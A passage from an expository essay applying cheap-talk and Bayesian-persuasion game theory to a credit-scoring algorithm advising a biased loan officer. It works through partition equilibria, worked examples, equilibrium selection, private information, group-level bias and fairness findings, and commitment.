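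This conclusion depends on the states being continuous. *Selecting Cheap-Talk Equilibria* (Chen, Kartik and Sobel, 2008) gives an example with only three possible states, 0, 1/2 and 1, and a bias below 1/4. Full revelation is then an equilibrium, because even the smallest possible lie would move the decision further from the algorithm's preferred one. If the bias is 0.2 and the state is 1/2, an honest report leads to a decision of 0.7, which is 0.2 too high for the algorithm. Reporting 0 leads to a decision of 0.2, which is 0.3 too low. A tool that reports whether an applicant has zero, one or several past defaults may be closer to this example than to a continuous score.

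### Dividing the states into cells

When the state is continuous, an informative recommendation rule can last only if it groups states together. In a partition equilibrium, the rule divides the scale into intervals, called cells, and the recommendation reveals only which cell contains the state. The groups must be intervals because the best decision for each side is assumed to rise with the state. If the higher of two decisions is better for the algorithm in one state, it is also better in every higher state.

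When all states between 0 and 1 are equally likely, two conditions determine the cells. The boundaries are $a_0 = 0 < a_1 < \dots < a_N = 1$, and $y_i$ is the decision in the cell from $a_{i-1}$ to $a_i$.

As before, the officer decides the average state in the cell plus her bias:

$$y_i = \frac{a_{i-1} + a_i}{2} + b.$$

At each boundary, the decisions on either side must be equally far from the algorithm's ideal, which is the boundary itself:

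$$a_i - y_i = y_{i+1} - a_i.$$

If the lower decision were closer, the algorithm would also send the lower recommendation for applicants just above the boundary, and the boundary would move up. Putting the first condition into the second gives

$$(a_{i+1} - a_i) = (a_i - a_{i-1}) - 4b.$$

The officer's bias raises both decisions by $b$, which brings the lower one $b$ closer to the boundary and takes the upper one $b$ further away. For the two decisions to be equally far from the boundary, half the length of the lower cell has to exceed half the length of the upper cell by $2b$. Each cell is therefore $4b$ shorter than the one below it.

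When the officer is too generous by the bank's standards, the low recommendations are the vague ones, because describing a good applicant as slightly worse brings her decision closer to the bank's ideal. Understating stops helping the bank only if the lower recommendation is a bad fit for that applicant. A wide bottom cell has this effect because it also contains very weak applicants, who pull the officer's decision down so far that it is too low for a good applicant even by the bank's standards. High recommendations can be more precise because exaggerating to an officer who already leans high does little for the bank. Praise from a colleague known for harsh judgements is believable for much the same reason. If the officer is harsher than the bank, the high recommendations are the vague ones.

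### A worked example

With $b = 0.12$ and two cells, the lower cell is 0.48 longer than the upper one and the lengths add up to 1, so the cells are $[0, 0.74]$ and $[0.74, 1]$. The officer decides $0.37 + 0.12 = 0.49$ after "low" and $0.87 + 0.12 = 0.99$ after "high". Both decisions are 0.25 from the boundary at 0.74.

| State $m$ | Recommendation | Decision | Algorithm's ideal | Officer's ideal |
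|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | Low | 0.49 | 0.10 | 0.22 |
| 0.49 | Low | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.61 |
| 0.70 | Low | 0.49 | 0.70 | 0.82 |
| 0.80 | High | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| 0.95 | High | 0.99 | 0.95 | 1.07 |

(The simple version allows decisions above 1.)

Neither side can do better by changing its rule alone. For an applicant at 0.70, "low" leads to a decision 0.21 from the algorithm's ideal and "high" to one 0.29 away, so "low" is better for the algorithm. At 0.80 the distances are 0.31 and 0.19, so "high" is better. For an officer with $b = 0.10$, the low/high rule failed with a split at 0.5 but works with a split at 0.70.

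For an applicant at 0.10, both sides would prefer a much lower decision than 0.49, but the algorithm can't communicate this credibly. Suppose it added a third recommendation, "very low", for states below 0.25, and the officer believed it. She would decide 0.245 after "very low" and 0.615 after "low", which would now cover only 0.25 to 0.74. The algorithm would then do better by sending "very low" for every applicant up to 0.43, halfway between those two decisions. Once the officer noticed, she would stop taking "very low" to mean a state below 0.25.

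The equilibrium is also hard on applicants near the boundary. The officer decides 0.49 for an applicant with a chance of 0.73 but 0.99 for a nearly identical applicant with a chance of 0.75, a jump that neither the bank nor the officer wants.

The wording of the recommendations doesn't matter. In Xu and Dean's version, the algorithm picks a number at random from within the cell, so the officer would learn the same thing from a recommendation of 0.31 as from one of 0.68, that the state is below 0.74. A recommendation can thus look precise but carry very little information. Wolitzky shows that the messages can always be relabeled so that each one names the action that follows. The algorithm could then recommend either 0.49 or 0.99, and the officer would always comply. An auditor who counted overrides would find none and might conclude that the algorithm controlled the decisions, even though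 the officer had added her full bias to every one. Compliance with recommendations is therefore a poor measure of control when the decision-maker is strategic.

The officer can best-respond without seeing the code. She only needs to know the average state in each cell, which here is the share of applicants who repay, 37% of those rated "low" and 87% of those rated "high". She can learn these rates if she lends to enough people in both groups and the bank doesn't change the rule in the meantime.

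### How many cells can there be?

Three cells are impossible with $b = 0.12$. If the top cell had length $L$, the other two would have lengths $L + 0.48$ and $L + 0.96$, which already add up to more than 1. In general, with $N$ cells, the top one has length

$$L = \frac{1}{N} - 2b(N-1).$$

This has to be positive, so $N$ cells fit only if $2bN(N-1) < 1$. The largest number that satisfies the condition is

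$$N(b) = \left\lceil -\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\sqrt{1 + \frac{2}{b}}\, \right\rceil,$$

where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. For $b = 0.12$ the expression inside is 1.60, which gives two cells. *Linguistic Indirectness in Public Cheap-Talk Games* (2025) states the same result as thresholds, $\frac{1}{2N(N+1)}$, and applies it to conversations with witnesses. In its model, other listeners can increase the effective bias and so reduce the number of cells. The thresholds for one, two and three cells are 1/4, 1/12 and 1/24, and the maximum drops by one each time the bias rises to a threshold. Xu and Dean write at one point that $N(b)$ is nondecreasing in $b$, but this must be a slip, since their next sentence says that closer objectives allow more informative equilibria.

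$N(b)$ is the maximum number of cells, and there is an equilibrium for every whole number of cells from 1 to $N(b)$. The one-cell equilibrium is uninformative, and in it an officer with $b = 0.12$ decides 0.62 for everyone. She ignores the recommendations because they are uninformative, and the algorithm can't gain by making them informative while she ignores them. Because this equilibrium always exists, it is trivial to find some equilibrium of a cheap-talk game, as Babichenko, Talgam-Cohen and colleagues (2024) point out in *Algorithmic Cheap Talk*, but finding a good one is harder.

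### Which equilibrium should we expect?

Most applications assume the equilibrium with the most cells. One argument for this is that both sides do better on average. With $b = 0.12$, moving from one cell to two reduces the officer's expected loss from 0.083 to 0.035 and the algorithm's from 0.098 to 0.050. More generally, Sobel states that under a regularity condition, which the uniform example satisfies, there is exactly one equilibrium for each number of cells, and both sides' expected payoffs rise with that number.

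Chen and colleagues don't find this argument compelling, because an adviser who already knows the state may prefer a less informative equilibrium. For an applicant at 0.62, the uninformative equilibrium produces exactly the algorithm's ideal decision, while the two-cell equilibrium produces a decision of 0.49. The uninformative equilibrium is better for the algorithm for every applicant between about 0.56 and 0.80, a quarter of all applicants. This objection seems weaker for software than for a human adviser, since a bank sets up its tool before it meets any applicant and presumably cares about the average. But the tool and the officer still need some way to arrive at the same equilibrium.

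The usual ways of ruling out implausible equilibria don't help here, because they only restrict how the officer may interpret a recommendation she never expected to receive. Recommendations don't directly affect either side's payoff, so the algorithm can use every available one in any equilibrium, for example by choosing among them at random, and then none is unexpected. A stricter test by Joseph Farrell assumes that there are always unused messages with a plain meaning. This test is too strict, since it rejects every equilibrium of the uniform example whenever there is more than one.

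Chen and colleagues propose a condition called "no incentive to separate". In their model the adviser is biased upward, so the condition applies to the lowest state. In the loan case the algorithm is biased downward relative to the officer, so the condition applies to the highest state, an applicant who is certain to repay. An equilibrium fails the condition if, for that applicant, the algorithm's payoff is lower than it would be if the officer knew the state.

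With $b = 0.12$, an officer who knew that $m = 1$ would decide 1.12, which is 0.12 from the algorithm's ideal. In the uninformative equilibrium she decides 0.62, which is 0.38 away, so this equilibrium fails. In the two-cell equilibrium she decides 0.99, which is 0.01 away, so it passes. Chen and colleagues prove that at least one equilibrium always passes, and that under the regularity condition only the equilibrium with the most cells passes.

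The test uses the best applicant because that is where the officer has the least reason to doubt the algorithm. An algorithm that favors less generous decisions than the officer does never gains by rating a weaker applicant as perfect, since this would make the officer's decision even more generous. If it rates someone as certain to repay, the officer should believe the rating.

Chen and colleagues also show that the condition follows from small, realistic changes to the model:

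- **Some proof.** Suppose the algorithm can prove that an applicant is at least as good as he really is, perhaps by showing the officer a verified salary. This eliminates the equilibria that fail the test and adds no new ones.
- **A few simple players.** Suppose there is a small chance that the algorithm is honest, and a small chance that the officer takes recommendations at face value. As these chances shrink to zero, the equilibria approach ones that pass.
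- **A small cost of lying.** The same happens if misreporting carries a small penalty that shrinks to zero.

The last two results cover only equilibria where a better applicant never gets a lower recommendation. With lying costs, a higher recommendation must also never lead to a lower decision. Both changes seem plausible for banks, because some tools give truthful scores, some officers react mechanically, and a regulator may fine a bank for misleading scores.

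If the algorithm could instead prove that an applicant is no better than he really is, for example by showing a verified record of missed payments, all the coarse equilibria would disappear. The algorithm would prove this about the weakest applicant in a cell, because otherwise the officer would treat him as an average member of the cell and be far too generous. The weakest of those remaining would then be in the same position, and so on up the scale until the officer knew every state. In this model, then, a bank that wants to inform a generous officer gains more from being able to document bad news than good news.

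*Effective Communication in Cheap-Talk Games* (Gordon, Kartik and colleagues, 2022) uses learning to choose among equilibria. The players again adjust repeatedly to each other's last rule, but the adviser must choose from a finite list of messages in a fixed order, such as grades. The adviser never gives a better state a lower grade, and the decision-maker never responds to a higher grade with a lower decision. If the list is long enough and only one equilibrium passes the "no incentive to separate" test, the players' rules converge to that equilibrium from any starting point.

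Nearly the opposite happens in Xu and Dean's turn-by-turn game. A small calculation with $b = 0.12$ shows why. Three grades, C, B and A, at first split the scale into equal thirds. The officer responds to the current boundaries, the algorithm moves them to suit her decisions, and the two steps repeat.

| Revision by the algorithm | Boundary between C and B | Boundary between B and A |
|---|---|---|
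| Start | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.79 |
| 2 | 0.54 | 0.88 |
| 3 | 0.61 | 0.94 |
| 4 | 0.66 | 0.99 |
| 5 | 0.70 | 1 |
| Eventually | 0.74 | 1 |

The algorithm understates more and more, as before, and after five revisions nobody gets an A. But it can't go lower than C. As better applicants start getting Cs, the officer's decision after a C rises, and a B comes to mean a very good applicant. The adjustments get smaller and the process settles at the two-cell equilibrium. In the log-odds game, by contrast, the recommended odds can shrink forever without reaching zero, so there is always room for another correction. An officer who sees a tool that never awards its top grade might think it was badly calibrated, but Gordon and colleagues predict that only the grades at one end of the list will stay in use.

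The uninformative equilibrium is also unstable under this process. If everyone got a C, the officer would assume a B came from the best applicant, and the algorithm would start giving Bs to strong applicants. This depends on how she interprets a grade she has never seen. If she ignores such grades, the uninformative equilibrium is stable.

These results all support the equilibrium with the most cells, but they rely on the orderly structure of the loan example. With other priors, more than one equilibrium can pass the test, and Gordon and colleagues show that the outcome then depends on where the players start. Babichenko and colleagues prove that when states and decisions have no natural order, finding the adviser's best equilibrium is NP-hard in general, so no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time. It is just as hard to determine whether any equilibrium leaves the decision-maker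 better off than ignoring the adviser. They also find a fast method for choices between two actions, such as approving or refusing a loan. Best responses are also a demanding assumption for programs that learn by trial and error, because these programs may never settle.

### When the two sides agree at the extremes

The cells above come from a constant bias. In Xu and Dean's example, where the officer multiplies the odds, the two sides agree at 0 and 1, and their disagreement shrinks towards zero near those points. The 1982 theorem doesn't cover this example because it requires the two sides to disagree in every state. Xu and Dean therefore leave out a small margin at each end, apply the theorem to the middle, and illustrate the result with four cells. They argue that the middle contains the interesting cases, because the two sides have little to compete over when an applicant is unambiguous.

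Leaving out the extreme cases changes the game, however. An officer who receives a low recommendation has to consider everyone who might have received it, including the applicants near zero, whom the analysis omits. The cells in the middle form an equilibrium only if both sides already know that the applicant is not an extreme case.

We can work out the cells for the whole range. With $e^b = 2$, equally likely states and squared losses, the officer's ideal is $2m/(1+m)$, and her best response in each cell is the average of this ideal over the cell. The condition at the boundaries is the same as before.

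| Number of cells | Boundaries | Decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 0.61 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.48, 0.92 |
| 3 | 0.69, 0.94 | 0.48, 0.90, 0.98 |

A fourth cell adds a boundary near 0.99 and hardly moves the others. Each further boundary is roughly six times closer to 1 than the last, so the number of cells appears to have no limit. This is consistent with a result that *Pricing for Information Revelation in Demand Response* (2026), a paper on electricity pricing, takes from earlier work. In that result, if the bias is linear, there can be infinitely many messages when the two sides agree at some state within the range, but only finitely many when the bias is strictly in one direction everywhere.

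The narrow cells appear at the top because the algorithm's and the officer's ideals agree there and fall at different rates as the applicant's chance drops. If the chance falls from 1 to 0.98, the algorithm's ideal falls by 0.02 and the officer's by only about 0.01. *Coarse Information Design* (2023) describes the same pattern in a simpler model, where the adviser reacts more strongly to the state than the decision-maker does and the intervals narrow towards the state where they agree.

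The bank and the officer agree completely about an applicant who is certain to default, but the algorithm can't single out that applicant for her. If the chance of repayment rises from 0 to 0.02, the algorithm's ideal decision rises by 0.02 and the officer's by about 0.04. Suppose the algorithm tried to single out the applicants below 0.02. Their average chance is 0.01, so the officer would choose about 0.02. That is the algorithm's ideal for an applicant at 0.02, so it would send the same recommendation for slightly better applicants too. The group would keep growing until it included everyone below about 0.7.

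The extra cells at the top make little practical difference. With three cells, the top one contains 6% of applicants, and a fourth would separate out only about 1%. Xu and Dean's main conclusion, that only coarse information gets through, therefore holds for most applicants. Their result that the number of cells is finite holds only for the middle range, and the maximum depends on how much of the top they leave out. Each time the part left out shrinks by a factor of six, about one more cell fits.

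## What does the algorithm still control, and how does that change with the bias?

With $b = 0.12$, the officer chooses 0.62 for every applicant in the uninformative equilibrium. In the two-cell equilibrium, she chooses 0.49 for 74% of applicants and 0.99 for the other 26%, which also averages 0.62. The recommendations make her decisions more accurate but no less generous on average.

### The average decision is fixed

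This holds for every recommendation rule. With squared loss, the officer's best response to any recommendation is the expected state plus her bias, $y = E[m \mid n] + b$. Averaging over all the recommendations she might receive gives

$$E[y] = E\big[E[m \mid n]\big] + b = E[m] + b.$$

The second step is just the fact that when applicants are sorted into groups, the group averages, weighted by group size, add up to the overall average. This is true however the rule sorts them, so the proof covers an honest rule, a scrambled code and a steering rule that the officer has worked out. If the bank widens "low" to include better applicants, the average state rises in both groups, so the officer's decisions after "low" and after "high" both go up. Together these rises exactly offset the fall for the applicants who were moved from "high" to "low".

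In the curved version of the model, the average decision also always equals the average of the officer's ideal, which is 0.61 when $e^b = 2$ and all states are equally likely.

The algorithm could put a mechanical officer's average decision anywhere within her range, but with a strategic officer it can affect only how closely her decisions follow the state. The strategic officer's decisions vary from case to case exactly as much as $E[m \mid n]$ does, so they are all identical if the recommendations are uninformative, and they track the state one for one if the recommendations reveal it. She also wants the recommendations to be informative, since more information lowers her own loss too.

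The result holds only if the officer knows the rule, her prior is right on average, and she is free to choose any number. If decisions can't exceed 1, for example, then with $b = 0.12$ the average decision is 0.613 when she knows every state and 0.620 when she knows nothing. With yes-or-no decisions, the average can change much more.

The assumption of squared loss also matters. Suppose the officer instead minimises the absolute distance from her ideal, so she chooses the median state plus $b$. The bank could send one recommendation for all states from 0 to 0.31 and from 0.70 to 1, and reveal the exact state in between. The median after the shared recommendation is 0.305, because slightly more than half of those applicants are weak. The average decision falls from $0.50 + b$ to $0.38 + b$, so an officer with $b = 0.12$ would decide 0.50 on average, which is the bank's ideal. This works only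 if she can rely on the bank to follow such an unusual rule.

### Where the algorithm's loss comes from

The algorithm's expected loss has two parts:

$$E[(y-m)^2] = b^2 + E[\mathrm{Var}(m \mid n)].$$

The first part, $b^2$, comes from the difference in preference, and no recommendation rule can reduce it. The second is the information loss, which both sides bear equally. In an equilibrium with $N$ cells, the average length of a cell is $1/N$ and each cell is $4b$ shorter than the one below. A cell of length $\ell$ contains a share $\ell$ of the applicants and has a variance of $\ell^2/12$, so the information loss is the sum of $\ell^3/12$ over the cells. This works out to

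$$\frac{1}{12N^2} + \frac{b^2(N^2-1)}{3}.$$

The first term is what $N$ equal cells would lose, and the second is the extra cost of their being unequal. For the equilibrium with the most cells, the figures are:

| Bias $b$ | Cells | Information loss | $b^2$ | Algorithm's total loss | Share of the state's variance that decisions follow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.0033 | 0.0001 | 0.0034 | 96% |
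| 0.04 | 4 | 0.0132 | 0.0016 | 0.0148 | 84% |
| 0.08 | 3 | 0.0263 | 0.0064 | 0.0327 | 68% |
| 0.12 | 2 | 0.0352 | 0.0144 | 0.0496 | 58% |
| 0.25 | 1 | 0.0833 | 0.0625 | 0.1458 | 0% |

*Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) gives the same cell counts and losses for the first four biases, as a benchmark for testing language models.

The last column is also the slope of a line fitted to the officer's decisions plotted against applicants' true repayment chances. At $b = 0.12$, an applicant with a 0.10 better chance would get a decision about 0.058 higher on average. The slope falls to 0.27 at $b = 0.20$ and is zero from $b = 0.25$ upward.

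When the bias is small, nearly all of the algorithm's loss comes from lost information. The share is 97% at $b = 0.01$ and still 71% at $b = 0.12$. This is because the information loss is roughly $b/3$ when $b$ is small, while the loss from differing preferences is $b^2$, so halving a small bias roughly halves the information loss and quarters the preference loss. A bank whose officers differ from it by one percentage point loses 0.0034 per case, but would lose only 0.0001 if they knew every applicant's true chance. The rest of the loss arises because the officers cannot take the tool's recommendations at face value.

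The number of cells is only a rough guide to how much information gets through. At $b = 0.08$, the top cell contains only 1.3% of applicants, so the three-cell equilibrium is barely better than a two-cell one. As the bias rises, a cell shrinks gradually to nothing before it disappears, so the loss rises smoothly even though the number of cells drops in jumps.

How informative a recommendation appears also depends on the measure. Hasani Balyani and colleagues divide the scale into 20 equal bins and calculate how much a recommendation narrows down the bin, from 0 for no information to 1 for full revelation. The best equilibrium scores 0.53 at $b = 0.01$ and 0.18 at $b = 0.12$. These scores are much lower than the variance shares of 96% and 58% because they count every distinction the recommendation fails to make, including those that hardly affect the decision. The variance share is the better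 measure for an owner who cares about squared distance.

### When the officer already knows part of the answer

So far, the officer has learned nothing about the applicant's chance of repaying from the features she sees. Suppose instead that these features narrow the chance to an interval of width $w$, with every value in it equally likely. Suppose also that the algorithm has access to the same features and to this distribution.

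Stretching the interval to length 1 turns this into the original game with a bias of $b/w$. Two cells are possible only if $b/w$ is below 1/4, so the recommendations become uninformative once $w$ is at most $4b$. With $b = 0.12$, that happens at a width of 0.48:

| Width $w$ | Most cells | Officer's loss without recommendations | Officer's loss with them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 2 | 0.0833 | 0.0352 |
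| 0.80 | 2 | 0.0533 | 0.0277 |
| 0.60 | 2 | 0.0300 | 0.0219 |
| 0.48 | 1 | 0.0192 | 0.0192 |
| 0.30 | 1 | 0.0075 | 0.0075 |

The officer always gains from knowing more in this case, but the algorithm's contribution falls quickly to zero. At a width of 0.48, the algorithm still has a lot of information that she lacks, since her range covers almost half the scale. Its contribution depends on the size of the disagreement relative to what she has left to learn. A bias that has little effect in a varied pool of applicants can therefore eliminate the tool's influence in a pool that earlier screening has made uniform.

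Matters are less favourable to the officer if her information is private, say from an interview that the algorithm can't observe. Moreno de Barreda (2024), in *Cheap Talk With Two-Sided Private Information*, gives a small example. In loan terms, an applicant's chance is 0, 1/2 or 1, each equally likely, and the officer's bias is 1/3. Without an interview, the algorithm can credibly single out the applicants who are certain to repay:

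- If it tells the truth about such an applicant, the officer decides 4/3, which is 0.33 too high for the algorithm.
- If it sends the recommendation for the other two states, she decides 0.58, which is 0.42 too low. The truth is better.

Now suppose she also holds an interview, which points to the right state 70% of the time. If the algorithm understates, a good interview leads her to rule out the worst state and choose 0.83, only 0.17 from the algorithm's ideal. This makes understating worthwhile, so she can no longer believe any recommendation. Her expected loss rises from 0.042 with the algorithm alone to 0.071 with the interview, because the interview is worth less to her than the advice she loses.

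In general, the officer's own evidence pulls her decision towards the truth, so the algorithm loses less by sending a misleading recommendation. A weaker effect discourages vague recommendations. The algorithm can't predict exactly what she will do after one, and with squared losses this unpredictability increases its expected loss. Moreno de Barreda proves that the first effect is strong enough for some sufficiently large bias below 1/4 to end all communication, whatever the quality of the officer's signal, and that for any bias, a sufficiently precise signal ends it.

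In between, communication usually gets worse but does not stop. Moreno de Barreda works through the case of $b = 0.05$ and a signal equal to the true state plus a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.3. For the loan officer, this signal is the interview, and with it the widest cell, at the bottom of the scale, grows from 53% to 61% of applicants. Her total loss is 0.0162 with the interview and 0.0159 without it. She would do slightly better if she could promise never to hold interviews, but once she has the recommendation, she always gains from holding one. If the error's standard deviation is below about 0.17, the interview is accurate enough to leave her better off overall.

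These losses are small and depend on how the errors are distributed. If the errors are spread evenly over a range, the officer is worse off only for a narrow set of ranges. But a cost of investigating can make things worse. She may then interview only after vague recommendations, because the precise ones already give her enough information. The algorithm gains more from a vague recommendation in this case than if she interviewed everyone, and for a bias between 1/12 and 1/4 it conveys even less information.

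Advice gets worse in related models, but they differ on who loses. In Lai (2014), *Expert advice for amateurs*, the decision-maker privately knows whether the state is above or below some threshold. She responds less to the advice, the adviser slants it more, and for some thresholds this harm outweighs the value of what she knows. Moreno de Barreda notes that before learning her threshold, Lai's decision-maker still gains on average. Moreno de Barreda also describes Chen (2012), which compares public information that arrives before the adviser speaks with public information that arrives afterwards. The widths in the table above apply when the information arrives before the adviser speaks.

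The most extreme result comes from *Cheap Talk with an Informed Receiver*, where the states are discrete and neither side knows the state for certain. If the decision-maker is as well informed as the adviser, she learns nothing from the advice, however small the bias. Moreno de Barreda explains that the two sides in this model want different things only when the evidence is unclear. Advice matters only when the adviser's evidence conflicts with the decision-maker's, and that conflict is what makes the evidence unclear. *Informationally Robust Cheap-Talk* (2023) studies advisers who want the same decision whatever the state, with only two possible states, and finds that some equilibria break down when the decision-maker has even a tiny amount of private information.

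So far, the officer's information has been about the same thing that the algorithm knows. Suppose instead that the state is the sum of two unrelated parts, one that only the file reveals and one that only the interview reveals. The officer adds her part to her decision, and the algorithm's ideal decision includes the same part, so it doesn't affect the gap between them. The cells are then the same as they would be without the interview, and she gets the full benefit of both the recommendation and the interview. Chiba and Hori (2020), in *Two-sided Strategic Information Transmission*, let the decision-maker first tell the expert what she knows. When the two parts add or multiply, this has no effect on the quality of the expert's advice. Asking the officer what she knows, as Xu and Dean suggest, might therefore do little to improve the recommendations in such cases.

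### When the bias differs between groups

If an officer's bias varies with the features she sees, each group of applicants has its own equilibrium. For example, three groups might have the same distribution of repayment chances, but the officer agrees with the bank about the first, wants decisions 0.10 higher for the second, and wants them 0.10 lower for the third. The algorithm can report exact repayment chances for the first group. The cells meet at 0.70 for the second group and at 0.30 for the third.

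| True chance of repaying | Decision, no bias | Decision, bias +0.10 | Decision, bias −0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.55 |
| 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.55 |
| Average over all applicants | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

A larger bias in either direction shifts decisions and also makes them coarser, so the officer's favour helps some of the people she favours and hurts others. Applicants in the second group with a chance between 0.45 and 0.70 get worse terms than identical applicants in the first, because the officer can't tell them from much weaker ones. At 0.60, they get worse terms even than applicants in the group she is harsh on. An auditor who compared the groups only around that point would get the direction of her bias wrong.

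In the third group, the strongest applicants suffer most. The vague cell is now at the top, so an applicant with a 0.97 chance of repaying gets the same 0.55 as one with a 0.35 chance. The harshness accounts for 0.10 of the stronger applicant's shortfall, and the lost information accounts for the rest.

The gaps between the group averages equal the differences in bias, which are 0.10 between the first group and each of the others, and 0.20 between the second and the third. Since the average is fixed within each group, no recommendation rule can narrow these gaps as long as the officer understands the rule. Lowering a favoured group's scores would correct a mechanical manager, but it has no effect on the average for a strategic one.

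### Wrong beliefs respond differently from preferences

The officer's average decision is fixed on the assumption that her prior is right. If she believes that a group's average chance is 0.40 when it is actually 0.50, her average decision for that group is $0.40 + b$ when the recommendations are uninformative and $0.50 + b$ when they are fully informative. An algorithm can therefore change her average decision by correcting a mistaken belief, but it cannot change her preferences.

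*On the Fairness of Machine-Assisted Human Decisions* (Gillis, McLaughlin and Spiess, 2021) shows that a decision-maker's bias can reverse the usual advice about protected characteristics such as gender. In the paper's model, the decision-maker and the algorithm's designer both want only accurate predictions, but the decision-maker overestimates the difference between two groups. The algorithm gives her an average outcome from past cases, calculated either for both groups together or for each separately.

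Suppose men's probability of repaying is 0.05 higher than that of women with the same file, but the officer believes the gap is 0.20. If a computer made the decisions, using the combined average would treat men and women alike, while using separate averages would produce a gap of 0.05. Leaving gender out would reduce the disparity but, with enough data, would also make the predictions somewhat less accurate.

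With the officer deciding, the combined average corrects her view of applicants in general but contains no information about the difference between men and women, so her gap stays at 0.20. The separate averages do contain that information. If she gives the data four-fifths of the weight and her prior one-fifth, her gap falls to $0.8 \times 0.05 + 0.2 \times 0.20 = 0.08$. Gillis and colleagues prove that with enough data, separate averages lead to both smaller disparities and more accurate decisions in such cases, as long as some evidence could change the officer's belief.

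If the officer's gap came from a preference, the separate averages would not shrink it. If she knew that the true gap was 0.05 but wanted to give men terms 0.15 better than that gap justified, her average gap would be 0.20 with either tool. One way to tell mistaken beliefs from preferences is therefore to give officers group-specific information and see whether the gap shrinks, although a gap that persists could also reflect a rigid belief.

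Gillis and colleagues tested the effect of separate averages in an online experiment, whose results they describe as preliminary. The 1,241 participants made 14,248 guesses about how well other people had done on a maths test, and were paid for accuracy. They saw each test-taker's age, gender and education, along with the average score of similar test-takers. This average either combined men and women or covered only the test-taker's own gender.

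Women had scored higher than men on average. Yet participants who saw combined averages rated women lower than men, once the profiles were weighted to match the real mix of test-takers. Among participants who saw gender-specific averages, the difference was indistinguishable from zero. The averages themselves showed the opposite pattern, since the combined ones were balanced between women and men and the gender-specific ones favoured women. The model predicts this kind of reversal.

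But in the unweighted results, where the profiles of men and women had the same mix of ages and education, participants who saw combined averages rated men and women about equally. Gender-specific averages raised the ratings of women above those of men, which made the ratings more accurate but widened the gap. Participants apparently misunderstood how education relates to scores for each gender, rather than simply marking women down. The theorem concerns people who are alike in everything but gender, so the weighted result matches its general idea better than its exact conditions. The experiment also had no strategic adviser, since participants saw only true averages, and Gillis and colleagues leave differences in preference to future work.

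### When one side is unsure of the bias

So far both sides have known $b$, but a bank that gives one tool to hundreds of officers probably doesn't know each officer's bias. With squared loss, the algorithm's best option is to respond to the officers' average bias, $\bar b$. The cells are then the same as for a known bias of $\bar b$, but the algorithm's loss rises by the variance of the biases. If half the officers have no bias and half have a bias of 0.24, all of them get the two-cell recommendations for $b = 0.12$. The unbiased officers are worse off as a result, because a tool that could identify them could give them all its information.

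The algorithm matters more if the officer is unsure what it is for. Moreno de Barreda cites papers on advisers whose preferences are uncertain, including Morgan and Stocken's (2003) application of cheap talk to finance. In these papers, more information can get through because the decision-maker reacts less strongly to what she hears.

A worked example shows how this happens. Let the officer's bias be 0.30, which is too large for any communication if she knows that the tool serves the bank. Suppose she thinks it equally likely that the vendor built the tool around her own aims, so that its ideal is $m + 0.30$. There is then an equilibrium with two recommendations:

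- She decides 0.70 after "low" and 1.14 after "high".
- A tool that serves the bank sends "high" only when the state is above 0.92.
- A tool that serves the officer sends "high" whenever the state is above 0.62.

She can believe "high" because it usually comes from a tool that serves her, and "low" reduces her decision less than it would if she trusted it completely. Her expected loss is 0.049, compared with 0.083 if she knew that the tool served the bank. But if she knew that it served her, the loss could be zero, so in this equilibrium she would still gain on average from finding out whom it serves.

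The uncertainty also loosens the limit on control. The officer's average decision across both kinds of tool is still 0.80, the average state plus her bias, but it is 0.73 with the tool that serves the bank and 0.87 with the one that serves her. A bank that hides its objective can therefore get less generous decisions even from an officer who reasons perfectly, as long as enough other tools serve the officer. Her overly generous decisions with those tools offset the less generous ones.

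## Does binding the algorithm to a fixed rule give it more control?

A bank could publish its tool's recommendation rule and commit to following it, instead of hiding the tool's objective. In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) work out how much an adviser can gain from this kind of commitment.

### How commitment persuades

Their main example is a prosecutor facing a judge. Of every 100 defendants, 30 are guilty. The judge wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent, and considers both errors equally bad. The prosecutor wants a conviction every time. He chooses how to investigate, including which witnesses to call and which forensic tests to order, but he must by law report whatever he finds.

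- If the investigation reveals nothing, the judge acquits everyone, because each defendant is more likely innocent than guilty.
- If it reveals everything, she convicts 30.
- The best investigation for the prosecutor implicates all 30 guilty defendants and 30 of the 70 innocent ones. Half of those implicated are guilty, which is just enough for the judge to convict, so she convicts 60.

The judge knows how the prosecutor designed the investigation, but she still can't do better than convict. Kamenica and Lin (2024), in *Commitment and Randomization in Communication*, point out that without the duty to report, he would call every defendant guilty and she would ignore him. He therefore gets no convictions from cheap talk, 30 from revealing the full truth and 60 from a well-chosen binding rule.

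Kamenica and Gentzkow also prove that an adviser can achieve anything possible with a binding rule by recommending decisions that the decision-maker always follows. They merge all the messages that lead to the same decision into one recommendation. If the decision was best after each of those messages, it is still best after the merged one. Testing a binding rule therefore only requires checking obedience, which means that following each recommendation is the decision-maker's best response.

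An adviser who can commit to a rule does at least as well as the same adviser would with any other form of communication, so the best committed rule sets an upper limit on what the adviser can achieve through recommendations.

### With a constant bias, the best rule is the truth

When the loan officer has a constant bias, the algorithm's expected loss is $b^2$ plus the information loss. Committing to a fixed rule lets the algorithm report the exact state credibly, which removes the information loss.

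At $b = 0.12$, the algorithm's loss falls from 0.0496 in the two-cell equilibrium to 0.0144, and the officer's loss falls from 0.0352 to zero. Her average decision stays at 0.62, so the algorithm gains control only in that her decisions now follow the state exactly, with each one 0.12 above the algorithm's ideal.

An algorithm with its own objective still does best by reporting each applicant's chance truthfully. It could gain by understating any single applicant's chance, but the officer's average decision is fixed, so understating routinely gains it nothing. The freedom to understate lowers its payoff by 0.0352 per case.

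*Communicating with Anecdotes* (2022) reaches a similar result for an adviser who can pass on only one true anecdote. When the adviser commits to a rule for choosing it, the best rule for the adviser is also the best for the listener, as if they had the same preference.

### An officer who overreacts

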